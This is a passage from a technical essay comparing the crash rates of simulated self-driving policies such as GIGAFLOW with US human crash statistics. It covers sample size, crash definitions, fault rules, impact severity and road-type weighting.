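| 10 | 421,000 km | 14 million km | 281 million |

Planning for the first row would be unwise, because a policy that really was twice as safe as the national average would have only a 22% chance of driving 2.5 million km without a crash.

Running 50 million episodes, or 4.5 billion steps, would take about four hours at PufferDrive's reported training speed. The limited supply of recorded scenes is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Waymo's 574 hours of recordings contain roughly 13,000 km of driving at 22.5 km/h, and completing all of it without a crash would rule out only rates above one crash per 4,300 km. Researchers would have to reuse each stretch of recording about 200 times to reach 50 million episodes, and the repeats would not be independent.

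GIGAFLOW's long test avoids this limit because its vehicles start at random places and drive to random goals. Readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for its result without the number of incidents. If the average of 3 million km came from a single incident, the test would be too short to show a crash rate below the national human rate, since that would take 3.9 million km. Two incidents in 6 million km would be enough. The simulator can cover that distance in a few hours, so sampling error is probably not the main reason to doubt the result.

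On real roads, the same arithmetic calls for far more miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. That would take 100 vehicles about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

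Police-reported crashes are far more common than deaths. At the rate RAND used, 190 per 100 million miles, the same fleet would need 1.6 million crash-free miles, which it could drive in less than a month. This is about the same distance as the 2.5 million km in the table. A modest road test can therefore support a comparison based on police-reported crashes, but that comparison provides little direct evidence about deaths.

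### What more simulated driving cannot fix

Even RAND's harder standard is affordable in simulation. If GIGAFLOW's policy has an incident every 3 million km, it would have to drive about 290 million km to have 96 incidents. At the paper's price for training, that would cost less than $1,500. The policy makes 4.5 times as many decisions per simulated second in the long test as in training, so a few thousand dollars may be more realistic.

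Spending that money would make the estimate more precise, but it would not make the simulator more like real roads. Suppose real roads contain a hazard that the simulator leaves out, and it causes one crash per 500,000 km. The simulated distance between incidents would still be 3 million km, while the real distance would be about 430,000 km, roughly half the national human figure. Concentrating the simulated driving on dangerous moments reduces the computing needed, but it does not add the missing hazard either.

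Errors can also make the policy look worse. The Apple team found that once incidents became extremely rare, equally rare software bugs could account for most of them. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the failures, and separated bad driving from coding errors and numerical inaccuracies. Most of the remaining off-road events involved gaps in the simulated road surface, some less than a millimetre wide, caused by inaccuracies in the map files. During training, the researchers began to ignore any gap within 15 cm of the road.

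Such details matter more when crashes are rarer. A bug that produces one false collision per million kilometres would go unnoticed in a policy that collides every 12 km. But if a policy truly collides only every 3 million km, the same bug would cut the measured distance between collisions to 750,000 km, making the policy look worse than the national human figure when it is actually better. Measuring a crash rate of one per several million kilometres therefore requires a simulator that produces false collisions or misses real ones even less often than that.

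## Do the simulator and the human statistics count the same events?

The simulator and the human statistics count different events. A simulator counts every contact, however light, while the US national figure counts only police-reported crashes. The national figure also counts a two-car crash once, even though it involves two drivers. Both differences make human drivers look safer than they would under the simulator's rules. The simulator also records false collisions, such as when a scene begins with a pedestrian already inside the outline of the tested car.

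### Where the 829,000 km comes from

NHTSA estimated that US police reported about 6.1 million crashes in 2021. At one crash per 829,000 km (515,000 miles), that equals 3.14 trillion miles of driving, in line with the official estimate of roughly 3.1 trillion for that year. The crash count comes from the Crash Report Sampling System, which, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts*, replaced an older sample of police reports in 2016. The rate has changed little since 2021. It was one crash per 867,000 km in 2022, and the figures in NHTSA's newest overview, for 2024, work out to one per 858,000 km.

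These are distances per crash, which are longer than the distances that drivers cover between crashes because one crash can involve several vehicles. The National Safety Council (NSC), a US non-profit organisation, lists NHTSA's 2024 estimates of 6.18 million crashes involving 10.9 million vehicles, or 1.77 vehicles per crash. The average is below two because many crashes involve only one vehicle. On these numbers, a vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 484,000 km.

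GIGAFLOW's 3 million km is also a distance per vehicle, so the matching human figure for 2021 is roughly 466,000 km. The policy's distance is then 6.4 times the human one, not 3.6 times.

A common mistake is to compare a per-vehicle rate for automated vehicles with a per-crash rate for human drivers. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) lists five earlier publications that did this. In the 2022 data, the human rate per vehicle is 78% higher than the rate per crash. The paper's six authors all work for Waymo, which benefits from a higher human rate, but anyone can check this correction against public data.

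### Crashes that nobody reports

States differ in what they require police to record. Scanlon and colleagues give thresholds of $1,000 of damage in California and $300 in Arizona, while Pennsylvania requires that a vehicle be towed away. Drivers also fail to report many crashes above the threshold.

In a 2023 report by Blincoe and colleagues, NHTSA estimated that about 60% of crashes that only damage property, and 32% of those that cause non-fatal injuries, are not reported to police. The estimate draws on a telephone survey, insurance records and police data, some of it more than a decade old. Blanco and colleagues at Virginia Tech analysed recordings from cameras and sensors in study participants' cars. In 2016 they estimated that 84% of property-damage crashes went unreported, even counting only those with more than $1,500 of apparent damage.

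If 60% of crashes go unreported, the true number is 2.5 times the reported number, and if 84% do, it is 6.25 times. The table applies these estimates to the 2024 figures. The last two rows both use NHTSA's 32% for injury crashes. NSC publishes its own total.

| Human crashes counted, 2024 | Number | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 6.18 million | 858,000 km |
| NSC's estimate, with unreported crashes | 13.1 million | 404,000 km |
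| Scaled up, 60% of property-damage crashes unreported | 13.7 million | 387,000 km |
| Scaled up, 84% of property-damage crashes unreported | 30.4 million | 174,000 km |

The lower rows are more appropriate for a comparison with a simulator, which detects nearly every contact. Against those rows, GIGAFLOW's 3 million km would be 7 to 17 times the human distance, before any correction for the number of vehicles per crash. The mismatch in definitions works against the policy, so it can't explain why the policy looks better than the average driver.

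Even the lower rows leave out contacts that do no damage. Deaths are about a thousand times rarer than crashes with any damage. Scanlon and colleagues calculated US rates for 2022 at several levels of severity, counting only cars and other light passenger vehicles on surface streets, not motorways.

| Severity of the crash | Crashed vehicles per million miles | Distance per crashed vehicle |
|---|---|---|
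| Any damage or injury, 84% estimate | 19.8 | 81,000 km |
| Any damage or injury, 60% estimate | 8.94 | 180,000 km |
| Police-reported | 4.10 | 393,000 km |
| A vehicle towed away | 1.78 | 904,000 km |
| Any reported injury | 1.21 | 1.3 million km |
| An airbag deployed | 0.97 | 1.7 million km |
| Suspected serious injury or death | 0.11 | 15 million km |
| Death | 0.018 | 89 million km |

Police-reported crashes are often serious. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) estimates that 2.88 million of them in 2024, nearly half of the national total, left a passenger vehicle needing a tow or hurt someone outside a vehicle.

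Scanlon and colleagues call the rate of crashes with any damage the most uncertain of their benchmarks. They recommend comparing severe outcomes instead, such as airbag deployments, because police miss fewer of them. Even so, San Francisco's health department checked hospital records and found no police report for 39% of the vehicle occupants severely injured in traffic.

The recommendation is hard to follow in simulation. A simulator that only detects overlapping boxes does not model airbags or injuries, so researchers have to infer severity from impact speeds. Safety researchers have the least trust in the human crash rate that most resembles a simulator's collision count.

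### One crash every 24,800 km

The San Francisco figure comes from a University of Michigan study that Carol Flannagan and colleagues published in 2023. The robotaxi company Cruise worked on the study with the university, Virginia Tech and Cruise's owner, General Motors, and summarized the method in *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*. The researchers recorded 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. The data covered the whole city except some faster roads, such as those with speed limits above 35 mph.

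The data came from Michigan's large fleet and a smaller Virginia Tech fleet with more precise instruments. Some cars belonged to both, so the researchers could compare how many crashes each detection method found. A statistical model developed by Cruise then corrected for crashes one method or the other had missed. The result was 64.9 crashes per million miles, or one per 15,414 miles (24,800 km).

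Crashes that the two teams classed as "minor" or "minimal risk" make up 82% of the total rate. The researchers found 66 crashes above the lowest level of severity, or 11.8 per million miles (one per 137,000 km). Cruise puts the boundary at 5 mph, based on what Michigan's instruments could measure. It acknowledges that minor crashes may have been under-recorded and that the two fleets' data on them differed.

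Scanlon and colleagues note that the Michigan study identified crashes from a mix of sudden movements in the driving records and insurance information, without a clear threshold, so it is unclear how light a contact could be and still count. Their own estimates for San Francisco, scaled up from police reports, are only 10.5 to 17.6 crashed vehicles per million miles for any damage or injury. They could not tell whether they had scaled up too little, the Michigan team had counted lighter contacts, or both.

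Cruise also had a stake in the result, because it planned to judge its own driverless cars against this benchmark. But a rate that includes very light contacts is closer to what a simulator counts than any rate based on police records.

The table breaks the gap between the two human figures into steps. It uses 2022 data for the police-reported rates, which makes the total gap 35-fold instead of 33-fold.

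| Human rate | Per million miles | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes, whole country | 1.86 | |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes, whole country | 3.29 | 1.8 times |
| Passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes, San Francisco's surface streets | 5.86 | 1.8 times |
| Ride-hail crashes above the lowest severity, San Francisco | 11.8 | 2.0 times |
| All ride-hail crashes, San Francisco | 64.9 | 5.5 times |

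The factor of 1.8 for location in this breakdown is probably too low. California does not require local police to send the state their reports of crashes that only damaged property, and many of San Francisco's seem to be missing. In the state's data, 68% of the city's crashed vehicles were in crashes with an injury, compared with 29% nationally. If the city's actual mix matched the national one, its police-reported rate would be about 13.5 per million miles instead of 5.86. Location, road type and vehicle type would then account for a factor of 4.1, and the gap between police-reported crashes and the Michigan team's definition would account for a factor of 4.8.

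The city's true mix probably lies between these two cases, since dense streets with many pedestrians should produce more injuries per crash. In either case, differences in what counts as a crash explain more of the 33-fold gap than San Francisco's streets do. These differences account for a factor of 8 to 20, including the conversion from crashes to vehicles, so the gap does not mean that San Francisco's ride-hail drivers crash 33 times as often as other Americans in the ordinary sense of the word.

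### What the simulator counts

Waymax checks for overlapping boxes ten times per second. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between checks, so two cars could clip each other's corners without the simulator recording a collision. GIGAFLOW uses a stricter test, which traces the path of each vehicle's corners from one step to the next and checks whether any path crosses the other vehicle's box. A simulator can also record a collision that wouldn't happen on the road, because real cars have rounded corners and can pass each other when their boxes would touch.

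GIGAFLOW, the simulator built by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, detects collisions but does not simulate their effects, such as damage or injury, so a light touch and a head-on crash each count as one incident.

The simulators also count leaving the road as an incident. In GIGAFLOW, a vehicle is off the road if its centre or any of its corners is outside the road surface. Another check detects cars that straddle a traffic island with all four corners on the road. Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) count any vehicle that touches a road edge.

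The incidents behind GIGAFLOW's figure of 3 million km include an unknown number of events that would not be crashes on a real road. In a simulator without trees, a tyre that brushes a kerb and a car that leaves the road at speed both count as road departures. On a real road, police would not file a report on the first, but they might well file one on the second if the car hit a tree.

### Whose fault is a simulated collision?

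Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) count a collision as the tested car's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it at impact and the tested car was moving towards it. This rule excuses a car that another driver hits from behind. It can also excuse a car that turns left across oncoming traffic and is struck in the side, although police would usually blame the turning driver.

The nuPlan benchmark assigns fault differently, as *V-Max* (Charraut, Doulazmi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes. A car is always at fault if it hits a stopped vehicle, never at fault if it has itself stopped, and at fault if it occupies more than one lane. A car that cuts in and is hit from behind halfway through the lane change is therefore at fault under nuPlan's rules, but not under the 2026 study's rule. Under both, a car that comes to a sudden stop for no reason and is hit from behind is not at fault.

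Counting all collisions instead of only at-fault collisions can reverse a result. In the log-replay test from the 2026 study, adding ten minutes of human driving data raised the rate of all collisions from 2.7% to 3.9%, but lowered the at-fault rate by a third, from 2.1% to 1.4%. A likely reason is that policies trained with human data drive more slowly, so the replayed cars run into them more often.

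The Apple team examined each of GIGAFLOW's collisions and judged, without a fixed rule, whether the policy could have avoided it.

| Test | Cause, according to the team | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Waymax, 44,097 scenes | Simulated traffic, for example a car swerving into the policy's car | 104 (55.6%) |
| | Already in contact at the start, usually with a pedestrian | 78 (41.7%) |
| | Policy at fault | 5 (2.7%) |
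| nuPlan, 1,118 scenes | Invalid start or sensor noise, with objects appearing inside the car's box | 9 |
| | Pedestrians who could not react walking into the car | 4 |
| | Other vehicles running a red light | 2 |
| | Policy at fault | 0 |

Even for the five at-fault collisions, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention other contributing factors. In one, the policy was trying to get away from a simulated car approaching fast from behind.

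The team published videos of all the collisions, so others can check its judgements. But it had an obvious interest in the outcome, and nuPlan's automatic rules give a different result. GIGAFLOW scored 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, which corresponds to about 18 at-fault collisions in 1,118 scenes. That is slightly more than the 15 the team reviewed, perhaps because the score averages several runs. Nearly all of the policy's collisions apparently counted as at-fault under nuPlan's rules, while the team judged that none were the policy's fault. The team is surely right about collisions in which an object appears inside the car.

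### Should the policy be excused?

National statistics count drivers in crashes regardless of fault. A driver who is hit from behind while waiting at a red light is counted along with the driver who hit them. A policy's at-fault collisions should therefore be compared with an at-fault human rate.

If we assume that each crash has one driver who is mainly to blame, there are as many at-fault drivers as crashes, so the human average of 829,000 km per crash is also the distance per at-fault crash. For San Francisco, Cruise assumed that ride-hail drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes. It based this on the average number of vehicles per crash and on a review of some of the recorded crashes, which found that the drivers' share was slightly above half. Counting only at-fault crashes doubles the ride-hail drivers' distance per crash to 49,600 km. GIGAFLOW's five at-fault collisions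 in Waymax, roughly one per 440 km, are therefore about 113 times as frequent as the ride-hail drivers' at-fault crashes, compared with 56 times as frequent as all of their crashes.

One could argue in the policy's defence that artefacts of a test are not crashes. This is clearly right for the 78 scenes that began in contact, because no driver could have prevented those collisions and no real pedestrian was standing inside a car. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes the same problem. Its University of Tartu researchers reviewed 56 of their own policies' failures in Waymax, including road departures, and found that in 20% of them another vehicle had appeared in front of or inside the tested car.

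The 104 collisions blamed on simulated traffic are harder to dismiss. Real drivers also swerve, tailgate and run red lights, and a careful driver avoids many of the crashes that other drivers' mistakes would cause. If the policy is excused whenever someone else behaved badly, the test no longer measures this skill. Reviewers can also disagree about who behaved badly. The Tartu team attributed 11% of its policy's failures to the policy moving into another vehicle's lane, after which that vehicle hit it from the side or from behind. A more lenient reviewer might have blamed the traffic for some of these.

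Reviewing only the collisions also creates a bias. If simulated traffic sometimes causes collisions that real traffic would not, it probably also prevents some that would happen in real traffic, for example by braking sooner than a distracted person would. Reviewers can exclude the collisions that the simulator wrongly caused, but they never see the ones it wrongly prevented, so the review can only lower the policy's crash count.

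A fairer procedure would use an automatic check before the test to remove every scene that starts in contact, then count all other collisions. By that standard, GIGAFLOW had 109 collisions in Waymax, or 0.25% of scenes. If the simulated traffic drives too badly for the result to mean much, the traffic should be improved.

### Human drivers also "collide" in simulation

Recorded human drives also have a collision rate in Waymax, 0.61%, but nearly all of those collisions are artefacts. The Tartu paper lists this rate with an off-road rate of 0.32%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list the same two figures and credit them to the original Waymax paper by Fu and colleagues, so the two later tables repeat one measurement and do not confirm it.

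A separate measurement by the Apple team supports the same conclusion. The team scored the recordings from Waymo's realism test, in which every road user repeats what it did in reality.

| Recorded road users | Share in a collision within a scene |
|---|---|
| The car that made the recording | 0.48% |
| Other vehicles | 0.76% |
| Cyclists | 5.5% |
| Pedestrians | 29.9% |

Nearly a third of the pedestrians are counted as being in a collision within nine seconds, which cannot be right. People walk close together, and the boxes drawn around them from sensor data are only approximate, so the boxes can overlap even when the people do not touch. The rates for cars are much lower but have the same problem.

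Ordinary human driving therefore gets a simulated collision rate of about 0.5%, when the true rate is practically zero. A policy with a collision rate of 5% is clearly worse than the people in the recordings. But at rates near 0.5%, the result depends mostly on errors in the bounding boxes and on how the simulated traffic behaves, and it no longer measures driving skill.

GIGAFLOW's collision rate of 0.43%, compared with 0.61% for the human drivers, isn't good evidence that the policy is safer than people, because the people almost certainly had no crashes. The two results also come from different versions of the software, since the Apple team first installed a correction for faults in Waymax's IDM traffic. Treating the human rate as a floor and subtracting it doesn't help either, because the policy would then have a negative collision rate.

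The collision rate of replayed human driving differs between simulators. Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) found no collisions in their exact replays in PufferDrive, whereas Waymax's rate would have meant about 60. One likely reason is that their collision rate includes only contacts with other vehicles, while many of the false contacts in Waymax involve pedestrians. Another is that the human row in the Waymax table comes from tests with IDM traffic, which can drift from its recorded positions and hit the replayed car.

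In PufferDrive, even replays of recorded human driving register some road departures. The exact replays left the road in 0.8% of cases, and replays restricted to the movements available to the policy did so in 1.2%. The self-play policies in the 2026 study left the road in 0.6% to 1.4% of their runs, which is about the same rate. In their earlier paper, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assumed that human road users have almost no collisions or road departures and treated zero as the best possible score. That was about right for collisions in PufferDrive but too strict for road departures.

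### How hard are the impacts?

The 2026 study also estimates severity. Its measure is delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity caused by an impact, which is one of the best predictors of injury to the people inside. For a car of mass m₁ that hits an object of mass m₂, the formula is

delta-v = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × (1 + e) × closing speed.

The constant e describes how much the vehicles bounce apart, and the researchers set it to 0.1. They estimate each vehicle's mass from the size of its box. When two cars of equal mass collide, delta-v is 55% of the closing speed, so hitting a parked car at 40 km/h gives a delta-v of 22 km/h.

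The table covers at-fault collisions in log replay. The closing speeds in the second column follow from the formula for cars of equal mass.

| Delta-v above | Closing speed above | Self-play only | Self-play with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mph | 3 km/h | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| 5 mph | 15 km/h | 61.6% | 56.9% |
| 15 mph | 44 km/h | 23.3% | 2.0% |

Training with human data therefore made severe impacts much rarer, and the highest delta-v fell from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s. The exact numbers are uncertain because the percentages fit totals of 172 and 51 collisions, not the 213 and 62 that Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) report, so the percentages probably leave out some collisions. On the smaller totals, training with human data reduced the number of collisions above 15 mph from 40 to one. The reported mean delta-v of 2.1 m/s for pure self-play is also too low, since the percentages imply at least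 2.5 m/s. Errors of this size are too small to explain the difference in severe impacts.

Delta-v is a poor measure of severity in pedestrian crashes. By the formula, a 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 36 km/h has a delta-v of only about 2 km/h, because the car hardly slows down. The pedestrian could die in a crash that would count as minor in the table. The San Francisco study avoided this problem by placing every crash with a pedestrian or cyclist in one of its more serious categories.

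These results allow a rough estimate of what share of simulated collisions would lead to a police report. The estimate assumes that police learn of no collisions with a delta-v below 5 mph, 16% to 40% of those between 5 and 15 mph, and all of those above 15 mph. The middle range is in line with the two estimates for property damage. Under these assumptions, police would record 29% to 39% of the at-fault collisions of the policy trained by self-play alone, and 11% to 24% of those of the policy trained with human data.

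This correction is substantial but does not come close to closing the gap with human drivers. The policy trained with human data had an at-fault collision about every 8 km. Counting only collisions likely to be reported to police raises that distance to between 33 and 74 km, while the average American driver goes about 829,000 km between police-recorded at-fault crashes. The policies' collisions were not unusually gentle either, since more than half exceeded 5 mph. Only 18% of the crashes in the San Francisco study were above its lowest severity level, which ends at the same speed.

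No such estimate is possible for GIGAFLOW's 3 million km between incidents, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give no impact speeds for the long test and do not separate collisions from road departures. The training reward penalized fast collisions more heavily than slow ones, which should have made severe impacts rarer. If, for example, a quarter of the incidents were serious enough for a police report, the policy would drive 12 million simulated km between reportable crashes.

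## Is the simulated driving the same kind of driving?

A crash rate depends on the roads and conditions as well as on the driver. The US national figure averages over motorways, city streets and country roads, in all weather and at all hours. The GIGAFLOW policy drove its 3 million km between incidents in simulated towns, at about 20 km/h and with no rain or darkness. Other policies drive nine-second scenes that researchers selected from recordings. Not all of these differences favour the policy, because city streets have more crashes per mile than motorways. In that respect, a policy tested only in towns has a harder task than the average American driver.

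### A crash rate is a weighted average

Suppose we sort all driving into n conditions, such as types of road. A driver's overall crash rate R is then

R = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₙλₙ,

where λᵢ is the driver's crash rate in condition i and wᵢ is the share of the total distance that the driver covers in that condition. The shares add up to 1.

In the 2022 data that Scanlon and colleagues compiled for US passenger vehicles, surface streets accounted for 75.8% of the distance driven and had 4.10 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. Motorways and similar roads accounted for the other 24.2% and had a rate of about 1.34. The overall rate is therefore 0.758 × 4.10 + 0.242 × 1.34, or 3.43. A driver who was average on both types of road but never used a motorway would have a crash rate 19% above the national average.

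Differences in the weights can even reverse a comparison, as the following invented numbers show. The rates are crashes per million miles.

| | Rate on easy roads | Rate on hard roads | Share of distance on easy roads | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 4 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Policy | 1.2 | 4.8 | 90% | 1.56 |

The policy's overall rate is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 4.8, or 1.56, which is 38% below the human rate. Yet the policy crashes 20% more often than humans on both easy and hard roads. It looks safer only because it does most of its driving where crashes are rare. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and the two overall rates alone are not enough to detect it.

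Standardisation solves the problem by applying the same weights to both drivers. The policy's crash rate is then 20% higher than the human rate, whichever driver's weights are used. With the policy's weights, humans would have 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with the policy's 1.56. With the human weights, the policy would have 3.0 crashes per million miles, compared with 2.5 for humans.

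The two sets of weights agree here because the policy is worse by the same proportion on both types of road. Suppose instead that it had 0.5 crashes per million miles on easy roads and 8 on hard ones. With its own weights, its rate would be 1.25, slightly lower than the 1.3 for humans. With the human weights, its rate would be 4.25, which is 70% higher than the human rate with the same weights. The policy would have done slightly better than people on the trips it drove, but replacing all human drivers with it would cause many more crashes.

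Using the policy's weights also takes less data. Researchers need only the policy's total number of crashes, the distance it drove in each condition, and human crash rates for the same conditions. To use the human weights, they need the policy's crash rate in every condition, and few tests produce enough crashes to estimate that. If the policy has never driven in a condition, such as snow, neither method helps, because there is no crash rate to reweight.

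### What the national average includes

The table compares the driving behind the national human figure with the driving in GIGAFLOW's long test.

| Condition | National human figure | GIGAFLOW's long test | Whom the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | 24% of passenger-vehicle distance on motorways and similar roads | Urban road network | Humans |
| Time of day | All hours | No darkness | Policy |
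| Weather | All weather | None | Policy |
| Impaired drivers | Included | None | Policy |
| Speed | All speeds | About 20 km/h on average | Unclear |
| Traffic | From empty roads to congestion | 50 vehicles per simulated world | Unclear |

Researchers can estimate only some of these effects, because official mileage data are much less detailed than crash data. A police report usually gives the time and the weather, but a roadside traffic count becomes an annual average for that stretch of road. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) point out that the federal road-by-road data do not break mileage down by hour, weekday or month. They also found no data on how far people drive in severe weather, so researchers cannot convert a count of crashes in heavy rain into a crash rate.

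The effect of road type is the best documented. Every estimate shows that surface streets are more dangerous per mile than motorways, but the size of the difference varies. The national data imply that the crash rate on surface streets is about three times the motorway rate, though that ratio may be too high because the crash and mileage files classify roads separately. The county data from Scanlon and colleagues give ratios of 1.3 in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, 1.5 in Los Angeles and 1.8 in San Francisco. For fatal crashes in the 50 most populous urban areas, Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) puts the ratio at 2.3.

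Night driving is riskier than daytime driving but has a modest effect on the average crash rate, because people do so little of it. Waymo reports that only 1.5% of human mileage falls between midnight and 4 a.m. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that rates of the more serious kinds of crash in those hours are 2 to 6 times the average, depending on the day and the severity. Leaving those hours out would lower the average by 2% to 8%. The effect is similar with a broader definition of night. In San Francisco in 2016, 27% of driving took place between 6:30 p.m. and 6 a.m., and Chen and colleagues put the police-reported crash rate for those hours at about 1.3 times the average. Without them, the city's rate would have been about 9% lower. The lack of darkness in the simulation therefore favours GIGAFLOW's policy, but probably not by enough to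 change the result.

The effect of weather is harder to estimate. In the simulator, tyres never lose grip on ice and spray never hides the car ahead, whereas the human figure includes crashes in which these things happened. This favours the policy, but Chen and colleagues note that earlier studies of how weather affects the number and severity of crashes had mixed results.

Impairment, unlike the other conditions, is a property of the driver. The national crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is the right comparison for estimating what would happen if a policy replaced today's drivers, but not for judging whether the policy drives as well as a sober, attentive person. Even for the first purpose, the simulated traffic should include impaired drivers, since a policy on a real road would have to avoid them.

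Reweighting human crash rates by time of day mixes the effect of road conditions with the effect of who is driving. Human crash rates rise late at night partly because the roads are dark and partly because more drivers are drunk. A human benchmark weighted towards those hours is therefore higher than the rate a sober person would have on the same streets at the same time.

Low speed could bias the comparison in either direction. At 20 km/h a vehicle can stop within a few metres, which makes most conflicts easier to resolve. But a slow kilometre in a town takes longer and has more junctions than a kilometre of motorway, so other road users have more chances to make a mistake. Measuring by time instead of distance also changes the result. The GIGAFLOW policy drove 3 million km between incidents, which took about 153,000 hours. If American drivers average 50 km/h, a speed assumed here for illustration,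 they drive the 829,000 km between crashes in about 16,600 hours. The policy then drives 9 times as long between incidents as humans do between crashes, but 3.6 times as far.

Traffic in the long test may also have been light for a city. GIGAFLOW's eight maps have 136 km of lanes in total. If the test used all eight equally and at their original size, 50 vehicles per map would mean one vehicle per 340 m of lane. At 20 km/h, about 60 vehicles an hour would pass any given point in a lane. That is light traffic for central San Francisco, but not for a country road.

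### Moving the human benchmark to the right streets

Waymo's researchers have developed a way to match human crash rates to the places where an automated fleet drives. Chen and colleagues divided San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa counties into cells of about 1.27 km². For each cell, they calculated a human crash rate from police-reported crashes in 2022 and official traffic estimates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets. They then averaged these rates, weighting each cell by the distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered in it:

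adjusted human rate = (m₁λ₁ + m₂λ₂ + … + mₙλₙ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ).

Here mᵢ is the fleet's mileage in cell i and λᵢ is the human crash rate there. The result is the human crash rate standardised with the fleet's weights, an estimate of how often people would crash if they distributed their driving over the county as the fleet does. In effect, a human crash counts double if it happened in a cell where the fleet does twice as large a share of its driving as people do.

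The fleet's 21.9 million miles up to June 2024 were concentrated in busy commercial areas, while human driving was spread more evenly and included more residential streets. Adjusting for this difference raised the human rate in San Francisco from 5.86 to 8.08 crashed vehicles per million miles. The table shows the factor by which the adjustment changed each human rate.

| Severity of the crash | San Francisco | Maricopa County | Los Angeles |
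|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any reported injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Suspected serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

There were too few deaths for the last row to show a clear difference in any of the three counties.

All five authors work for Waymo, but the method does not always favour the company. When Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco, most of the fleet's miles were in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes. The factor was then below 1, and it rose above 1 as the service spread to the north-east of the city. For an earlier Waymo fleet that drove only in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, the factor was 1.01. The benchmark is called "dynamic" because it has to be recalculated whenever the fleet changes where it drives.

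They made a separate adjustment for time of day in San Francisco. The fleet did 40.5% of its driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Matching the fleet's hours raised the human rate by 7% for police-reported crashes and by 16% for crashes with a deployed airbag. They lacked the data to combine the two adjustments. In their newer study, Scanlon and colleagues combined them using hourly traffic data from a commercial provider. They estimate that people driving in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver in those counties.

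The adjustment is still coarse. Chen and colleagues could not use smaller cells because the federal data lack traffic counts for many local roads and police reports do not always give an exact location. Within a cell, the fleet may drive on busier or quieter streets than human drivers do. Chen and colleagues expect large cells to bring the adjusted rate closer to the unadjusted one, which would make the adjustment too small.

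The choice of streets makes a large difference over GIGAFLOW's 3 million km. Every row of the next table counts passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes.

| Human driving used as the benchmark | Distance per crashed vehicle | GIGAFLOW's distance as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country, all roads | 469,000 km | 6.4 |
| Whole country, surface streets | 393,000 km | 7.6 |
| San Francisco, surface streets | 275,000 km | 11 |
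| San Francisco, weighted to Waymo's streets | 199,000 km | 15 |

Matching by road type and place therefore makes the policy look better by a factor of up to 2.4. The last row isn't necessarily the right comparison, because nobody has shown that GIGAFLOW's towns are as difficult as central San Francisco, and the policy drove through them without pedestrians, cyclists or bad weather.

The cell-by-cell method cannot settle this question, because the towns are invented and have no human crash record. Researchers could instead sort the simulated distance by road type and apply human crash rates for similar real roads. They could start with *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues), which provides separate benchmarks for freeways and surface streets in several US urban areas. Researchers who use the map of a real city in their simulator, as those at the University of Tartu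 did with their own city, could go further and use the crash records of those streets.

### Scenes chosen because something happens

When a test consists of short scenes, the choice of scenes determines how much each kind of driving counts toward the collision rate. Ettinger and colleagues chose the scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset for their interactions, such as merges and unprotected turns. A random sample of driving would contain far more uneventful lane following. Because conflicts arise where paths meet, this selection should make a policy's collision rate higher than it would be in ordinary driving.

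The effect may be smaller than it sounds. Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) point out that in many of the dataset's scenarios, the recording car still reaches its destination without having to coordinate with anyone. An interaction may be between two other road users, or fall outside the nine seconds the scenario covers.

The effect is clearer in the 200 of 10,000 held-out scenarios where the recorded car's path crossed the most other paths. The table compares the at-fault collision rates in those scenarios with those in the main test, both in log replay.

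| Training | Main test | 200 most interactive scenarios | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.1% | 4.9% | 2.3 times |
| Self-play and 10 minutes of human driving | 1.4% | 3.0% | 2.1 times |
| Self-play and 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.6% | 3.7 times |
| Self-play and 3 hours | 0.6% | 2.8% | 4.7 times |
| Self-play and 30 hours | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.6 times |
| Imitation of the full Waymo dataset | 1.6% | 2.7% | 1.7 times |

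The paper summarizes this as a rise from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8% for policies that combine self-play with human data, excluding the policy trained with 10 minutes of human data. It also reports that these policies still beat the others "by the same margins", but this does not hold for at-fault collisions when the comparison is with imitation. The imitation policy had more than twice the at-fault rate of the policy trained with 30 minutes of human data in the main test, but the two were nearly level in the interactive scenarios. Which policy looks safer, and by how much, therefore depends on the mix of scenes.

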